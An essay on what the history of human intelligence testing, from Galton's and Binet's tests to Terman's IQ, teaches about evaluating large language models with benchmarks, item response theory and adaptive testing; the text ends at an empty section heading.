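# Lessons from the history of intelligence testing for AI evaluation

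## What intelligence tests and AI benchmarks have in common, and where the comparison breaks

An intelligence test is a set of short problems that a person works through under fixed conditions, with a rule that turns the answers into one or more scores for mental ability. Psychologists have built such tests since the 1880s, and schools, armies and employers have acted on the scores. Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems using a similar tool, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of the systems they compare today are large language models, programs that learn to continue a text by training on huge amounts of text, which lets them answer exam questions or write software.

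People use both intelligence tests and AI benchmarks to measure something they can't observe, such as intelligence or reasoning ability. Psychologists call this a construct. It has to be inferred from right and wrong answers, and that inference has gone wrong many times in some 140 years of testing people. Three problems recur. What a score reflects can change while the test keeps its name. People use scores for purposes the test wasn't built for. And a test can predict well even when experts disagree about what it measures.

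### From answers to a score

Suppose five people take a six-item test, with each right answer scored 1. A month later they take a second version, and after a year a supervisor rates their work from 1 to 5.

| Person | Items 1–6 | Total | Second test | Work rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cem | 1 1 0 1 0 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Dee | 1 1 1 0 1 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
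| Eva | 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The total is a plain count, so it gives every item the same weight, which is already a decision. Items 1 and 6 don't separate these five people, because everybody solved item 1 and nobody solved item 6. Real benchmarks have plenty of such items. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) looked at how 29 models answered 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. They had to drop 85 of the questions because every model got them wrong.

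The mean total is 3. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. The squared distances from the mean are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2, and the standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 1.41. Eva's score of 5 is 2 points above the mean, or about 1.41 standard deviations (2 ÷ 1.41). Her standing depends on who else took the test, and the distribution of scores in this reference group is called the norm.

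A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. The formula is r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²], where x̄ and ȳ are the two means. For the first and second test the top line comes to 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 8 and the bottom line to 10, so r = 0.80. This is an estimate of the test's reliability, meaning how far it gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. The same sum for test and work rating gives 6/10 = 0.60, the test's predictive validity: how strongly a score correlates with a later outcome outside the test. (Five people are enough for the arithmetic and for nothing else.)

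Neither figure shows what the test measures, which is a question of construct validity, and psychologists had no worked-out theory of that until the 1950s. High reliability can also make a test look better than it is. Sharma and colleagues compared models' scores on one half of the items with their scores on the other half and got a reliability of 0.96, but precision dropped sharply among the strongest models, the ones most leaderboard readers care about. The models ranged from 2024's GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.7, and with a spread that wide, almost any half of the test will put them in roughly the same order.

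### The episodes in order

- 1884: Francis Galton's laboratory in London, and then James McKeen Cattell's "mental tests" of 1890
- 1904: Charles Spearman's general factor, and the long dispute with Godfrey Thomson and Louis Thurstone
- 1905: the school test of Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon
- 1917–18: the US Army's tests of recruits
- 1939: David Wechsler's deviation IQ, in place of mental age
- 1940: Raymond Cattell's "culture-free" test
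- 1955: Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl on construct validity
- 1971: the US Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*
- 1972: Julian Stanley's first talent search, with the SAT for twelve-year-olds
- 1981–96: Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man*, *The Bell Curve*, and a task force of the American Psychological Association
- 1984: James Flynn's first paper on rising scores
- 1998 to the present: estimates of how well test scores predict job performance

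### The case for learning from human testing

Calling someone "intelligent" both describes and praises them. Philosophers call ideas that do both thick concepts, and "healthy" is another example. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) build on this idea to argue that anyone who builds a measure of intelligence, human or artificial, makes value judgements that look like technical ones.

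Task selection is the clearest case. SuperGLUE, a benchmark for understanding English, averages eight language tasks into one score for "general-purpose" understanding. HELM, a later benchmark, selects tasks by their social use, including toxic language detection, and its paper openly calls the choice contestable. Psychologists might avoid this problem by defining intelligence as the general factor, the single statistical dimension that summarises why scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that this definition does not help with narrower abilities such as working memory, or establish which abilities are worth measuring.

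To validate an IQ test, researchers have to choose what it should predict, such as grades, health or income. Benchmark makers face the same choice but often skip it by testing a model on held-out examples from the same dataset as its training examples, which shows only that the model can handle similar examples.

Their third parallel is path dependence. If a school gives low scorers fewer resources, their later scores suffer and the test seems to have been right. In AI, money and attention go to the kinds of model that top current benchmarks, so nobody finds out how well, say, Bayesian models would do with the same investment. This is the loosest of the three parallels, because the feedback loop harms the examinee in schools, whereas in AI it skews the direction of research. The argument as a whole is conceptual. It establishes that benchmark makers have these choices, but not how much any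 ranking would change if they chose differently.

### Adaptive testing

*Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025) proposes borrowing a technique from exams such as the GRE, which is used for graduate school admission. The computer chooses each question based on the answers so far, so the exam needs far fewer questions. AI evaluations usually give every model every item and average the results. According to the paper, one model's full run through the HELM benchmark takes over 4,000 hours of processor time or about $10,000.

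This requires a formula for how an item behaves. Item response theory supplies one:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the examinee's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is its discrimination (how steeply the chance of success rises with ability), and c is the chance of success by guessing. On a question with four options, c is about 0.25, so an examinee whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Ability is usually measured in standard deviations of the group whose answers were used to estimate a, b and c.

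Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, wrote the procedure out for language models:

1. Collect the answers of many models to all items and estimate a, b and c for each item. Li and colleagues used more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard, and discarded items that nearly every model solves or that barely track the total score.
2. Start the new model at ability 0, the middle of the scale, and give it the item whose difficulty lies closest.
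3. After each answer, update the ability estimate and its standard error, the likely size of the mistake in it.
4. Compute how much information each unused item would add at the current estimate, and draw one at random from the best five.
5. Stop when the standard error falls below a preset limit, after at least 30 items and at most 500.

Step 4 matters most. Ignoring guessing, an item's information is a²P(1 − P), which peaks at 0.25a² when the examinee has an even chance of answering correctly. An item that the model solves 95% of the time yields 0.0475a², less than a fifth of that. The procedure therefore moves toward items that the model has about an even chance of solving, which is also why strong GRE candidates find that the exam gets harder.

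Estimating a model's ability can take far fewer items than a full benchmark contains. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models complete descriptions of everyday situations, Li and colleagues used 41 of 5,600 items and came within 0.157 ability units, on average, of the estimate from the whole item bank. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% reliability from about 31 of the 4,985 items in a safety benchmark.

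The item values also expose bad questions. If weak models solve an item more often than strong ones do, the answer key is probably wrong. Truong and colleagues describe such checks on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where about 8.8% of the items had faults. One answer key accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". With the faulty items removed, DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second among eleven models. Finding faulty items seems a stronger argument for psychometrics than the savings from shorter tests, because 41 items that reproduce the result of 5,600 also reproduce any errors in that result.

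### The case against

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) objects to the different practice of giving a language model an IQ test, a bar exam or a personality questionnaire and interpreting the score as if a person had earned it. The paper compares this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where it may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

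Test makers choose and weight items according to how one population answered them. To use the test with another group, they need measurement invariance, which requires that among examinees with the same level of the construct being measured, the distribution of answers must not depend on the group.

Sühr and colleagues tested one questionnaire item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item correlated at 0.60 with that dimension, which therefore accounted for 36% of the variation in answers. Over 100 runs of GPT-4, the correlation was 0.25, so the dimension accounted for only about 6%. They also explain why average scores can hide such a failure. A model that always picks "agree a little" gets a 4 on ordinary items and a 2 on items with reversed scoring. These average to 3, which looks like a normal human score.

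The hundred runs stand in for a population, which the paper itself calls a disputable choice, since two runs of GPT-4 differ by chance, whereas two people differ because they are separate individuals. The evidence also concerns only personality, in a model from 2023. It is a good reason not to assume measurement invariance, but it is of little help in judging whether an arithmetic test has it.

In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo gives six reasons against using human tests on AI. One is that the system that solves one task is usually not the system that solves the next. The chapter's references end in 2021, and general-purpose language models have since changed that. Other reasons have held up better, such as that developers can build or train a system for a particular test, and that people and machines use very different resources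 to reach the same answer. Hernández-Orallo still thinks it would be a mistake to ignore what people who test humans have learned.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhuang and colleagues adopt the method but calibrate it on models, while Sühr and colleagues reject items calibrated on people and human names for whatever the scores reflect. Their main disagreement is over whether the method works without a well-defined population of examinees. Zhuang and colleagues think it does, because similar designs and overlapping training text make models behave regularly enough. The Stanford AIMS Lab claims more modestly that the formulas fit because right and wrong answers to items of varying difficulty have the same statistical structure whoever gives them. That is plausible, but a good fit does not show which ability the items measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct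 validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main dimension behind a large set of benchmark scores was mostly a proxy for model size, which has no counterpart in human testing.

### Five differences between people and models as examinees

There are few AI models to analyze. Sharma and colleagues had only 29 for 428 usable items, and their discrimination estimates for 14 to 26% of the items were so high that they had to cap them. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran 18,000 simulated conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings when the set of models is small or their abilities are not normally distributed.

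The 3,000 models used by Li and colleagues may not solve this problem, because many models are related. Sühr and colleagues note that many of the roughly 4,500 models on the public leaderboard derive from a handful of pretrained ones. Li and colleagues tested their procedure on a tenth of the same pool, so most of the test models probably had close relatives in the calibration set. Shared ancestry may not be the only reason models make similar errors, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 small models tended to err in the same direction on the same estimation questions (correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 on the more robust measures), and that models from one family were not distinguishably more alike than the rest. Similar training text or the questions themselves could explain this.

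A model can also be trained on the test. People cram too, but a model can pick up test questions, or close copies of them, from its training data without anyone intending it. This is called contamination. Zhuang and colleagues suggest using a check from human exams that flags any examinee who solves hard items but fails easy ones. This should catch a partial leak. If the whole benchmark has leaked, the model gets both easy and hard items right and the pattern disappears, so they propose comparing results across similar benchmarks instead.

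Models are easier to retest than people because a person remembers last month's questions, while a model can start fresh every time. This lets researchers reorder the answer options and compare the results, an advantage that Sühr and colleagues think psychologists would envy. According to *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), reversing the order of the questions can substantially change a model's answers, though it makes a negligible difference to people. Reliability for a model therefore has to include consistency across versions of a test as well as across occasions.

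Finally, models have no natural population to serve as a reference group. The choice of group matters because it changes the scores. If five people who solve nothing join the five in the table, the mean falls from 3 to 1.5 and the standard deviation rises from 1.41 to 1.80. Eva moves from 1.41 to 1.94 standard deviations above the mean, though her answers are the same. Someone testing people can justify a reference group, such as a representative sample of a country's adults, but the group for models is whatever developers happen to have released. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* proposes giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults and placing each AI system on their distribution. That would keep the reference group fixed, but it again raises the question of measurement invariance, since a task that calls for reasoning in an adult may call for something else in a model.

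## Galton's and Cattell's reaction-time tests, and why they were abandoned

The first attempts to measure intellect tested the senses and the muscles. The reasoning was roughly that everything a mind knows comes through the senses, so finer senses should make for a better intellect. Also, if thinking is a long series of simple nervous acts, a person who performs one such act quickly should be quick at all of them. The English scientist Francis Galton reported in 1883 that men of marked ability were unusually good at telling slightly different weights apart. According to the psychologist Charles Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904), Galton never checked this general impression systematically.

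Galton measured people on a large scale at the International Health Exhibition in London in 1884, where visitors paid threepence to have their eyesight, hearing, breathing power, strength of grip and more tested. In *On the Anthropometric Laboratory at the Late International Health Exhibition*, Galton (1885) counted 9,337 people, each measured in 17 ways. Reaction time was not among the 17. The closest measure was swiftness of blow, for which visitors punched a padded rod. Many missed the pad, broke the rod and hurt their knuckles, even after Galton replaced it with an oak one. By 1890 Galton also had a reaction timer, a pendulum that started swinging at a sound and showed the elapsed time when the person pressed a key.

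In that year the American psychologist James McKeen Cattell, in *Mental Tests and Measurements*, proposed ten tests that any laboratory could run in about an hour:

- strength of grip
- speed of an arm movement over 50 cm
- the smallest gap at which two points on the hand feel like two
- the pressure that causes pain
- the smallest noticeable difference in weight
- reaction time to a sound
- time to name ten colours
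- halving a 50 cm line by eye
- judging an interval of ten seconds
- the number of letters repeated after one hearing

Cattell wanted everyone to use the same procedure so that laboratories could combine their results. For reaction time, that meant taking three valid reactions and recording the fastest. He did not propose a way to find out whether these measurements tracked intellect. In remarks printed with the article, Galton asked for what would now be called evidence of validity, a comparison with "an independent estimate of the man's powers".

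### The Columbia results

Eleven years later Clark Wissler, a graduate student at Columbia, made that comparison. Cattell and his colleagues had been giving 60 to 70 Columbia freshmen a year more than twenty tests in about 45 minutes, usually three students at a time. In *The Correlation of Mental and Physical Tests*, Wissler (1901) correlated the results with one another and with the students' grades. Each student's reaction time was the average of three to five reactions. In the "marking A's" test, students crossed out the 100 A's on a sheet of 500 capital letters, and in the "logical memory" test, they wrote down a 100-word passage after hearing it.

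| Pair | Students | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time and college standing | 227 | −0.02 |
| Marking A's and college standing | 242 | −0.09 |
| Naming colours and college standing | 112 | 0.02 |
| Logical memory and college standing | 86 | 0.19 |
| Reaction time and marking A's | 252 | −0.05 |
| Latin and Greek | 121 | 0.75 |
| Latin and mathematics | 228 | 0.58 |
| Gymnasium and average grade | 119 | 0.53 |

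Wissler counted quickness as good, so a positive correlation means that quicker students did better. The tests barely correlated with grades, and the speed tests barely correlated with each other. Averaging all the tests into one score didn't help either. Even the gymnasium grade, which depended mostly on attendance, correlated with academic grades far better than any of the laboratory tests did.

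Wissler concluded that the tests "tell us nothing as to the general individual worth of college students", and went on to doubt that general ability existed at all. (Wissler didn't want psychologists to stop testing, and thought the result made further tests more desirable than before.)

Reaction-time tests also gave disappointing results outside Columbia. Spearman's review lists a study of about 1,200 children in New Haven whose reaction times did track their teachers' ratings, but several other studies found no such link. Alfred Binet got no useful results from reaction time in repeated trials and moved on to more complex tasks. Psychologists abandoned reaction time for a while as a practical measure of intellect.

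### Spearman's objection

In 1904, Spearman thought the whole literature was too badly executed to settle anything. Most researchers had given neither an exact correlation nor an estimate of chance error, though Wissler had given both in his Columbia study. Spearman also complained that nobody had defined the relationship they were looking for tightly enough to exclude irrelevant influences, or allowed for measurement error. Both of these complaints applied to Wissler's study too.

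Those errors do more damage than one might expect. Suppose each score is a true value plus a random error, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. In the formula for r, the errors add nothing on average to the top line, because their positive and negative products cancel. They do add to the bottom line, because random error widens the spread of scores. So the correlation shrinks toward zero, and testing more people doesn't cure it, as the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* also points out. Reliability is the share of a score's variance (its squared standard deviation) that comes from true values, which leads to Spearman's correction:

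true r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

In *Charles Spearman*, Revelle (2014) credits Spearman's two 1904 papers with introducing both reliability and this correction. Spearman used them to argue that a general factor existed after all.

The correction barely changes Wissler's correlation between reaction time and grades, though, because it was so close to zero. If the reaction times had a reliability of 0.5 and the grades 0.8, the correction divides −0.02 by √0.4, or about 0.63, which gives −0.03.

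The reliability of the reaction times may also have been higher than 0.5. Wissler found that students' first and fifth reaction times correlated at 0.31, and their fourth and fifth at 0.55. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of n trials is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between single trials. For five trials, this gives 0.69 from the lower correlation and 0.86 from the higher. Both figures overstate how stable the averages were, since all five reactions came from one sitting and people vary from day to day. Still, noise alone looks like a poor explanation.

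### What Wissler should have expected

Modern measurements let us work out what Wissler would have predicted if he had been better informed. For *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) tested 2,196 people from the Glasgow area, in three groups aged about 30, 50 and 69. Everyone took a ten-minute test of verbal and numerical reasoning. In the simple reaction-time test, they pressed a button each time a zero appeared, for 20 trials. In the four-choice test, they pressed whichever of four buttons matched the digit on the screen, for 40 trials.

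Simple reaction time correlated with the reasoning score at −0.27, −0.30 and −0.32 in the three age groups, and four-choice reaction time at −0.44, −0.47 and −0.53. The correlations are negative because they use raw times, and slower people scored lower. They would be positive in Wissler's coding.

So Galton's hunch was partly right. Part of the gap between the two tasks is noise, because simple reaction time had a retest reliability of only 0.67, against 0.92 for four-choice. But correcting for this, and for the reasoning test's own reliability of 0.92, moves the middle group's correlations only to about −0.38 for simple reaction time and −0.51 for four-choice. The four-choice task, which requires a decision, still correlates more strongly with reasoning, and Cattell's list included only simple reaction time.

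Why, then, did Columbia show nothing? The likeliest reason is range restriction: a correlation weakens when everyone in the sample has similar ability. Freshmen had passed the college's entrance examinations. Wissler regarded the resulting uniformity as a virtue, because correlation was supposed to require a homogeneous group. If u is the standard deviation of ability among the selected people divided by that in the population, selection on ability changes a correlation r to

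ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If the population correlation is 0.30, as in Der and Deary, and Columbia's freshmen varied 0.6 times as much as the population, the expected correlation between reaction time and a reasoning test falls to 0.19. Wissler, however, had grades rather than reasoning scores. Spearman called the grades the students' "general intelligence", but this seems too generous because they also correlated with gymnasium attendance. If grades correlated at 0.5 with ability among these students, and reaction time affected grades only through ability, the expected correlation is 0.19 × 0.5, or about 0.09. It drops to 0.08 if Wissler's reaction times had a reliability of 0.5 instead of 0.67.

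With 227 students, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√227, or 0.066. The 95% confidence interval around Wissler's correlation of −0.02 therefore runs from −0.15 to 0.11, which excludes 0.30 and 0.19 but not 0.09. If the true correlation had been 0.09, a study of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would have required about 970 students.

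The answer depends on the assumptions. Money may have decided who went to college in 1901 more than ability did. If u was therefore 0.8, the expected value is 0.12, just outside the interval. But Der and Deary found that the link with simple reaction time is steeper among low scorers, so the formula, which assumes a straight line, probably overstates the correlation in a college sample. The result for marking A's is harder to explain away, because its interval of −0.22 to 0.04 excludes even 0.09.

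Wissler was right that these tests were useless for judging individual students. Even in the full population, a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores. But results from 227 selected students were far from enough to justify the doubts about general ability.

### Mixing ages produces the opposite error

Wissler knew that these tests seemed to work better on children. He borrowed the anthropologist Franz Boas's explanation that children who are mature for their age do better at everything, so tests can correlate simply because they all reflect growth. Spearman also complained of researchers who threw together subjects "of all sorts and ages".

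When Der and Deary combined their three age groups, the correlation between four-choice reaction time and reasoning score was −0.58, stronger than in any single group. After they adjusted for age, it weakened to −0.49. Older people are slower and also score lower on the reasoning test, so a mixed-age sample contains a correlation due to age in addition to any correlation among people of the same age.

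We can estimate how much age contributes from the published averages. The 30-year-olds averaged 539 milliseconds and 39 right answers, the 50-year-olds 623 and 36, and the 69-year-olds 729 and 28. Given those means and the spread within each group, mixing the ages would produce a correlation of about −0.24 even if speed and reasoning were unrelated at every age.

### Noise in AI scores

AI evaluation has its own errors of observation. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write software, ran one unchanged agent five times. The total score barely changed, averaging 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94, but 16 of the 32 scenarios had a mix of passes and failures.

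Whether 0.94 is a lot depends on which models are being compared. If the scores on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 10 points, run-to-run noise makes up 0.88 of a variance of 100, and reliability is 0.99. Among a few leading models whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same noise makes up 0.88 of 2.25, and reliability falls to 0.61. Small tests are noisier. *Jais 3* (2026) ran each of its Arabic language models three times on every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, but on a test with only 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2.

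Spearman's correction can't establish which of two close models is better, because it adjusts a correlation across many examinees. Evaluators can find that out by averaging several runs of each model.

Repeating a test on the same model doesn't remove the noise from training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a model several times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. On a 1,000-question test, the choice of questions alone implies an error of about ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Retraining like this has no real counterpart in human testing, since nobody can raise the same student twice. The variation matters to a researcher who claims that one training method beats another after training only one model with each, but not to a company choosing between two finished models.

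Wissler also checked the scorers, and found that two instructors recorded average reaction times of 147 and 146 thousandths of a second, against 159 for a group of inexperienced observers. For AI agents, the scorer is often another language model. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no figure for agreement between scorers beyond what chance would produce. Caban picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so this proportion isn't an estimate for the whole field, but it does suggest that skipping the check is common.

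### Too few models, or too many generations

Conclusions about the best AI systems often rest on even smaller samples than Wissler's. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares scores on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The two correlate at 0.72 across 34 leading models. According to the paper, the link couldn't be seen among models from before 2025 because their coding scores covered too narrow a range.

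That range-restriction argument doesn't fit these numbers very well. The older models' coding scores ran from 16.8 to 49, a span of 32 points, and the newer ones' from 42 to 81, a span of 39. The bigger problem is surely that there were only five older models. With five cases, even an observed correlation of 0.72 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.98, so almost any result would have been uninformative.

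The obvious remedy is to include more models, but that brings back the problem of mixed ages. *One Capability or Many* (2026) reports that benchmark scores correlate at 0.79 on average across a wide pool of models, with every pair positive. This could reflect a general ability, or just the fact that newer models are better at nearly everything. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, which correlates at 0.88 with release date over 757 models. The paper acknowledges that almost any competent measure would correlate with release date this way. If two benchmarks each correlated at 0.88 with release date and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.77. Single benchmarks probably track release date less closely than a combined score does, so this doesn't show that release date explains all of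 the 0.79, but it could explain much of it.

A model's release date is only partly comparable to a person's age. Der and Deary had good reason to control for age, because they wanted to know whether quicker people of the same age reason better. A newer model is usually better because its developers improved the training, and a buyer choosing between an old model and a new one wants the score to reflect that improvement. But testing whether coding and science draw on one ability requires removing the effect of release date by comparing models released at about the same time. That again leaves few models, with similar scores.

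## Binet's school test and how it became a measure of inborn rank

By 1904 Alfred Binet had given up on reaction time, and the French government needed a way to identify children who couldn't keep up at school. That October the Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission on the teaching of "defective" children, and Binet joined it. According to a passage quoted in *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*, the commission decided that no child should leave an ordinary school for a special class without an examination certifying that the state of his intelligence kept him from benefiting normally from ordinary lessons.

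Doctors already made such judgements, but Binet thought they made them badly. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) complained that doctors listened to the parents and hardly looked at the child. Parents who wanted to keep a child in the regular school would praise his understanding. Others, hoping for a place in an institution with free board and lodging, might even teach him to act slow. Binet and Théodore Simon, a young physician, therefore devised a test that an examiner could give directly to the child.

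### The 1905 scale

The scale had thirty short tests of rising difficulty, from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between weariness and sadness. An examination lasted at most twenty minutes, so examiners skipped to the tests that looked decisive. According to Minton's (1998) *Introduction to "New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals"*, Binet and Simon tried out candidate tests on children aged two to twelve from schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums, and kept the ones that separated normal children from those thought to be retarded.

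Binet was after judgment, by which he meant good sense and the ability to adapt to circumstances. Sharp senses mattered little, since Helen Keller was blind and deaf and obviously intelligent. Memory didn't settle it either: Binet was studying a girl with an astonishing memory whom he still classed as an imbecile, then a technical term for moderate intellectual disability. Examiners therefore recorded absurd answers separately from merely missing or partial ones. Three of the tests show the range:

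- **Test 4.** The examiner shows the child half a bar of chocolate and a wooden cube of about the same size, and watches whether the child can tell by sight which one to eat.
- **Test 13.** The child has just picked the longer line in three pairs. The examiner now shows three pairs of equal lines and asks, "And here?" Some children keep finding a longer line, while others see that the lines are equal.
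- **Test 29.** The examiner folds a sheet of paper in four, cuts a triangle out of the edge that has a single fold, and asks the child to draw the sheet as it will look unfolded. The right answer is two diamonds, one in the centre of each half.

In 1908 Binet and Simon regrouped the tests by age, using results from a large sample of normal children. If at least 75% of six-year-olds passed a test, they assigned it to the six-year level. A six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight. This gave teachers a norm they could understand without statistics.

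### What Binet refused to claim

Binet opened the 1905 paper by limiting his aim to establishing the child's present state. He would not ask whether a disability was inborn or acquired, or predict whether the child could improve.

Binet also wrote that the scale does not, properly speaking, measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities "are not superposable". Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, explains what this means. To measure a table, you can lay rods side by side to check that they are equal, then count how many fit along it. Mental levels have no such unit. On a later American version of the scale, a child moves from the four-year to the five-year level by naming colours and fitting together a divided rectangle, and from nine to ten by spotting absurd statements and defining harder words. Each step counts as one year, but nobody can lay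 one step against the other to check that they are equal.

Michell infers, without direct evidence, that Binet took this idea from a French dispute over whether sensations can be measured. Ranking children is enough to decide which of them most need a special class, but it doesn't justify saying that one child is twice as far behind as another. Binet added that for practical needs the classification "is equivalent to a measure", and later testers relied on that exception far more than on his distinction between ranking and measuring.

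Binet later went further and attacked the idea that intelligence is fixed. *Les Idées modernes sur les enfants* (Binet, 1910; first published in 1909) describes teachers who wrote off slow pupils and philosophers who backed them up by calling intelligence a quantity that nobody can increase. Binet called this a brutal pessimism with no basis. He argued partly from the effects of practice, citing a typist who went from 300 to 1,100 words an hour after 56 daily sessions. He reasoned that if intelligence consists of many small functions, and each improves with exercise, then the whole should improve too, up to a limit that differs between people. This inference is shaky because someone can get much better at typing without getting better at anything else.

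His better evidence came from the new special classes. Binet gave the example of children who entered three years behind in their studies and were only two years behind a year later, so they had made two years' progress in one. He anticipated the objection that they had gained instruction rather than intelligence. He answered that poor attention or comprehension had stopped them learning before, and now they were learning. He wrote that it would be very hard, and perhaps useless, to try to find out how much of the gain was intelligence. The classes had no comparison group, and the gains were in dictation, reading and arithmetic. The results suggest that these children could learn much more than their teachers had assumed, but they are not evidence that the children's scores on Binet's own scale would have risen.

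### Goddard at Vineland

Henry Goddard ran the psychological laboratory at the Training School at Vineland, New Jersey, an institution for children whom Americans then called feeble-minded. He revised Binet's scale for American use. Crump Lab's *Intelligence testing* notes that in 1916 he also published Elizabeth Kite's translation of five of Binet's papers. Kite translated *débile*, Binet's word for the mildest category, as "moron".

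American translators also turned "mental level" into "mental age", which Minton thinks implied an ordered development that Binet had not intended. This seems a little unfair to the translators, since Binet had written in 1905 of children as years advanced or retarded. But he had also warned that a fifteen-year-old who is just learning to speak is not like a normal three-year-old, and the term "mental age" makes that difference easy to forget.

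Goddard's retests made the scores look permanent. In *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1916), the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman reported that Goddard had tested 352 Vineland children three years in a row. The scores of 109 did not change, and those of 232 changed by no more than two fifths of a year. (With the 22 who gained a year, Terman's counts add up to 363, so one of them must be wrong.) Terman took this as proof that such people stop developing and then stay at the same level. But the children had all stayed at the same institution, so their steady scores are little evidence of what different teaching might have done.

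Vineland also trained teachers to bring the test into schools. In one summer course, 58 teachers heard lectures, watched demonstrations and then tested one child a week for three weeks. About 88% of their results were within three fifths of a year of the mental age Vineland had on file. That is good evidence of agreement between examiners, but not of construct validity. Binet had insisted in 1909 that a result was worthless without interpretation, including a look at the child's home.

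The test soon reached the courts. Goddard supervised the testing of 100 juveniles in Newark, and the testers classed nearly half as feeble-minded. The true figure was probably lower, because Goddard's version was too hard at the upper end. Terman later studied 104 adults whose mental ages on the Stanford version were 12 to 14, above the usual range for feeble-mindedness. Half of them scored below 12 on Goddard's version.

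### Terman's revision

On Binet's scale the average five-year-old tested at nearly six and the average twelve-year-old at about eleven, so the same child could look nearly normal at five and disabled at fourteen. To correct this, Terman's team spent half a year training examiners, then tested every child within two months of a birthday at schools in communities of average social status. After excluding the foreign-born, they had results for about 1,000 children. Terman scored every record himself and rearranged the tests three times, until the median child at each age had a mental age that matched their actual age.

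The adult levels had a much weaker basis. They rested on 30 businessmen, 150 unemployed migrants, 150 adolescent delinquents and 50 high-school students.

Terman kept 51 of the 54 tests in Binet's last version, though he moved 32 of them to different ages, and added new ones to bring the total to 90. He dropped the trap with the equal lines because it barely correlated with the rest of the scale. The paper-cutting test had been the second-hardest item on a scale for finding slow schoolchildren, and Terman placed it among the tests for "superior adults".

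To check an item, Terman compared how often children with low, middling and high scores on the whole scale passed it. He rejected the item if the high scorers didn't pass it clearly more often. He described the items he kept as "immune to theoretical criticisms". But the check only shows that an item ranks children much as the rest of the scale does. If most of the scale had depended on vocabulary picked up at home, the check would have favoured other items that did too.

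Terman reported scores as an intelligence quotient, or IQ, which is mental age as a percentage of actual age. When children were retested after two to four years, their scores changed by 4 points on average, and never by more than 8. So a child's score predicted their later score fairly well, at least while their circumstances stayed much the same.

Terman's claim about the cause was much weaker. He attributed most of the gap between social groups to "original endowment". Children whom teachers placed in the superior social group had an average IQ of 107, against 93 for the inferior group, a gap of one year of mental age at seven and two years at fourteen. Binet had reported a similar gap, with rich children one or two years ahead of pupils in Paris primary schools, but he pointed to conversation with parents and a larger vocabulary.

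Terman cited five lines of evidence. Three were teachers' ratings of intelligence, progress through the grades and quality of school work, all of which a good home could improve. The fourth was the presence of bright and dull children in the same family, which shows that a shared home doesn't make siblings alike but can't explain why averages differ between social classes. The fifth compared older and younger children. Terman also tested twenty orphanage children, most of them from very poor homes. After at least two years in a good orphanage with an excellent village school, all but three were still below average. However, they had spent their earlier years elsewhere, and there was no comparison group. Terman said that moving a large number of very young children from poor homes into the best homes available would settle the matter, and admitted that nobody had done this on any scale.

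### The eugenic programme

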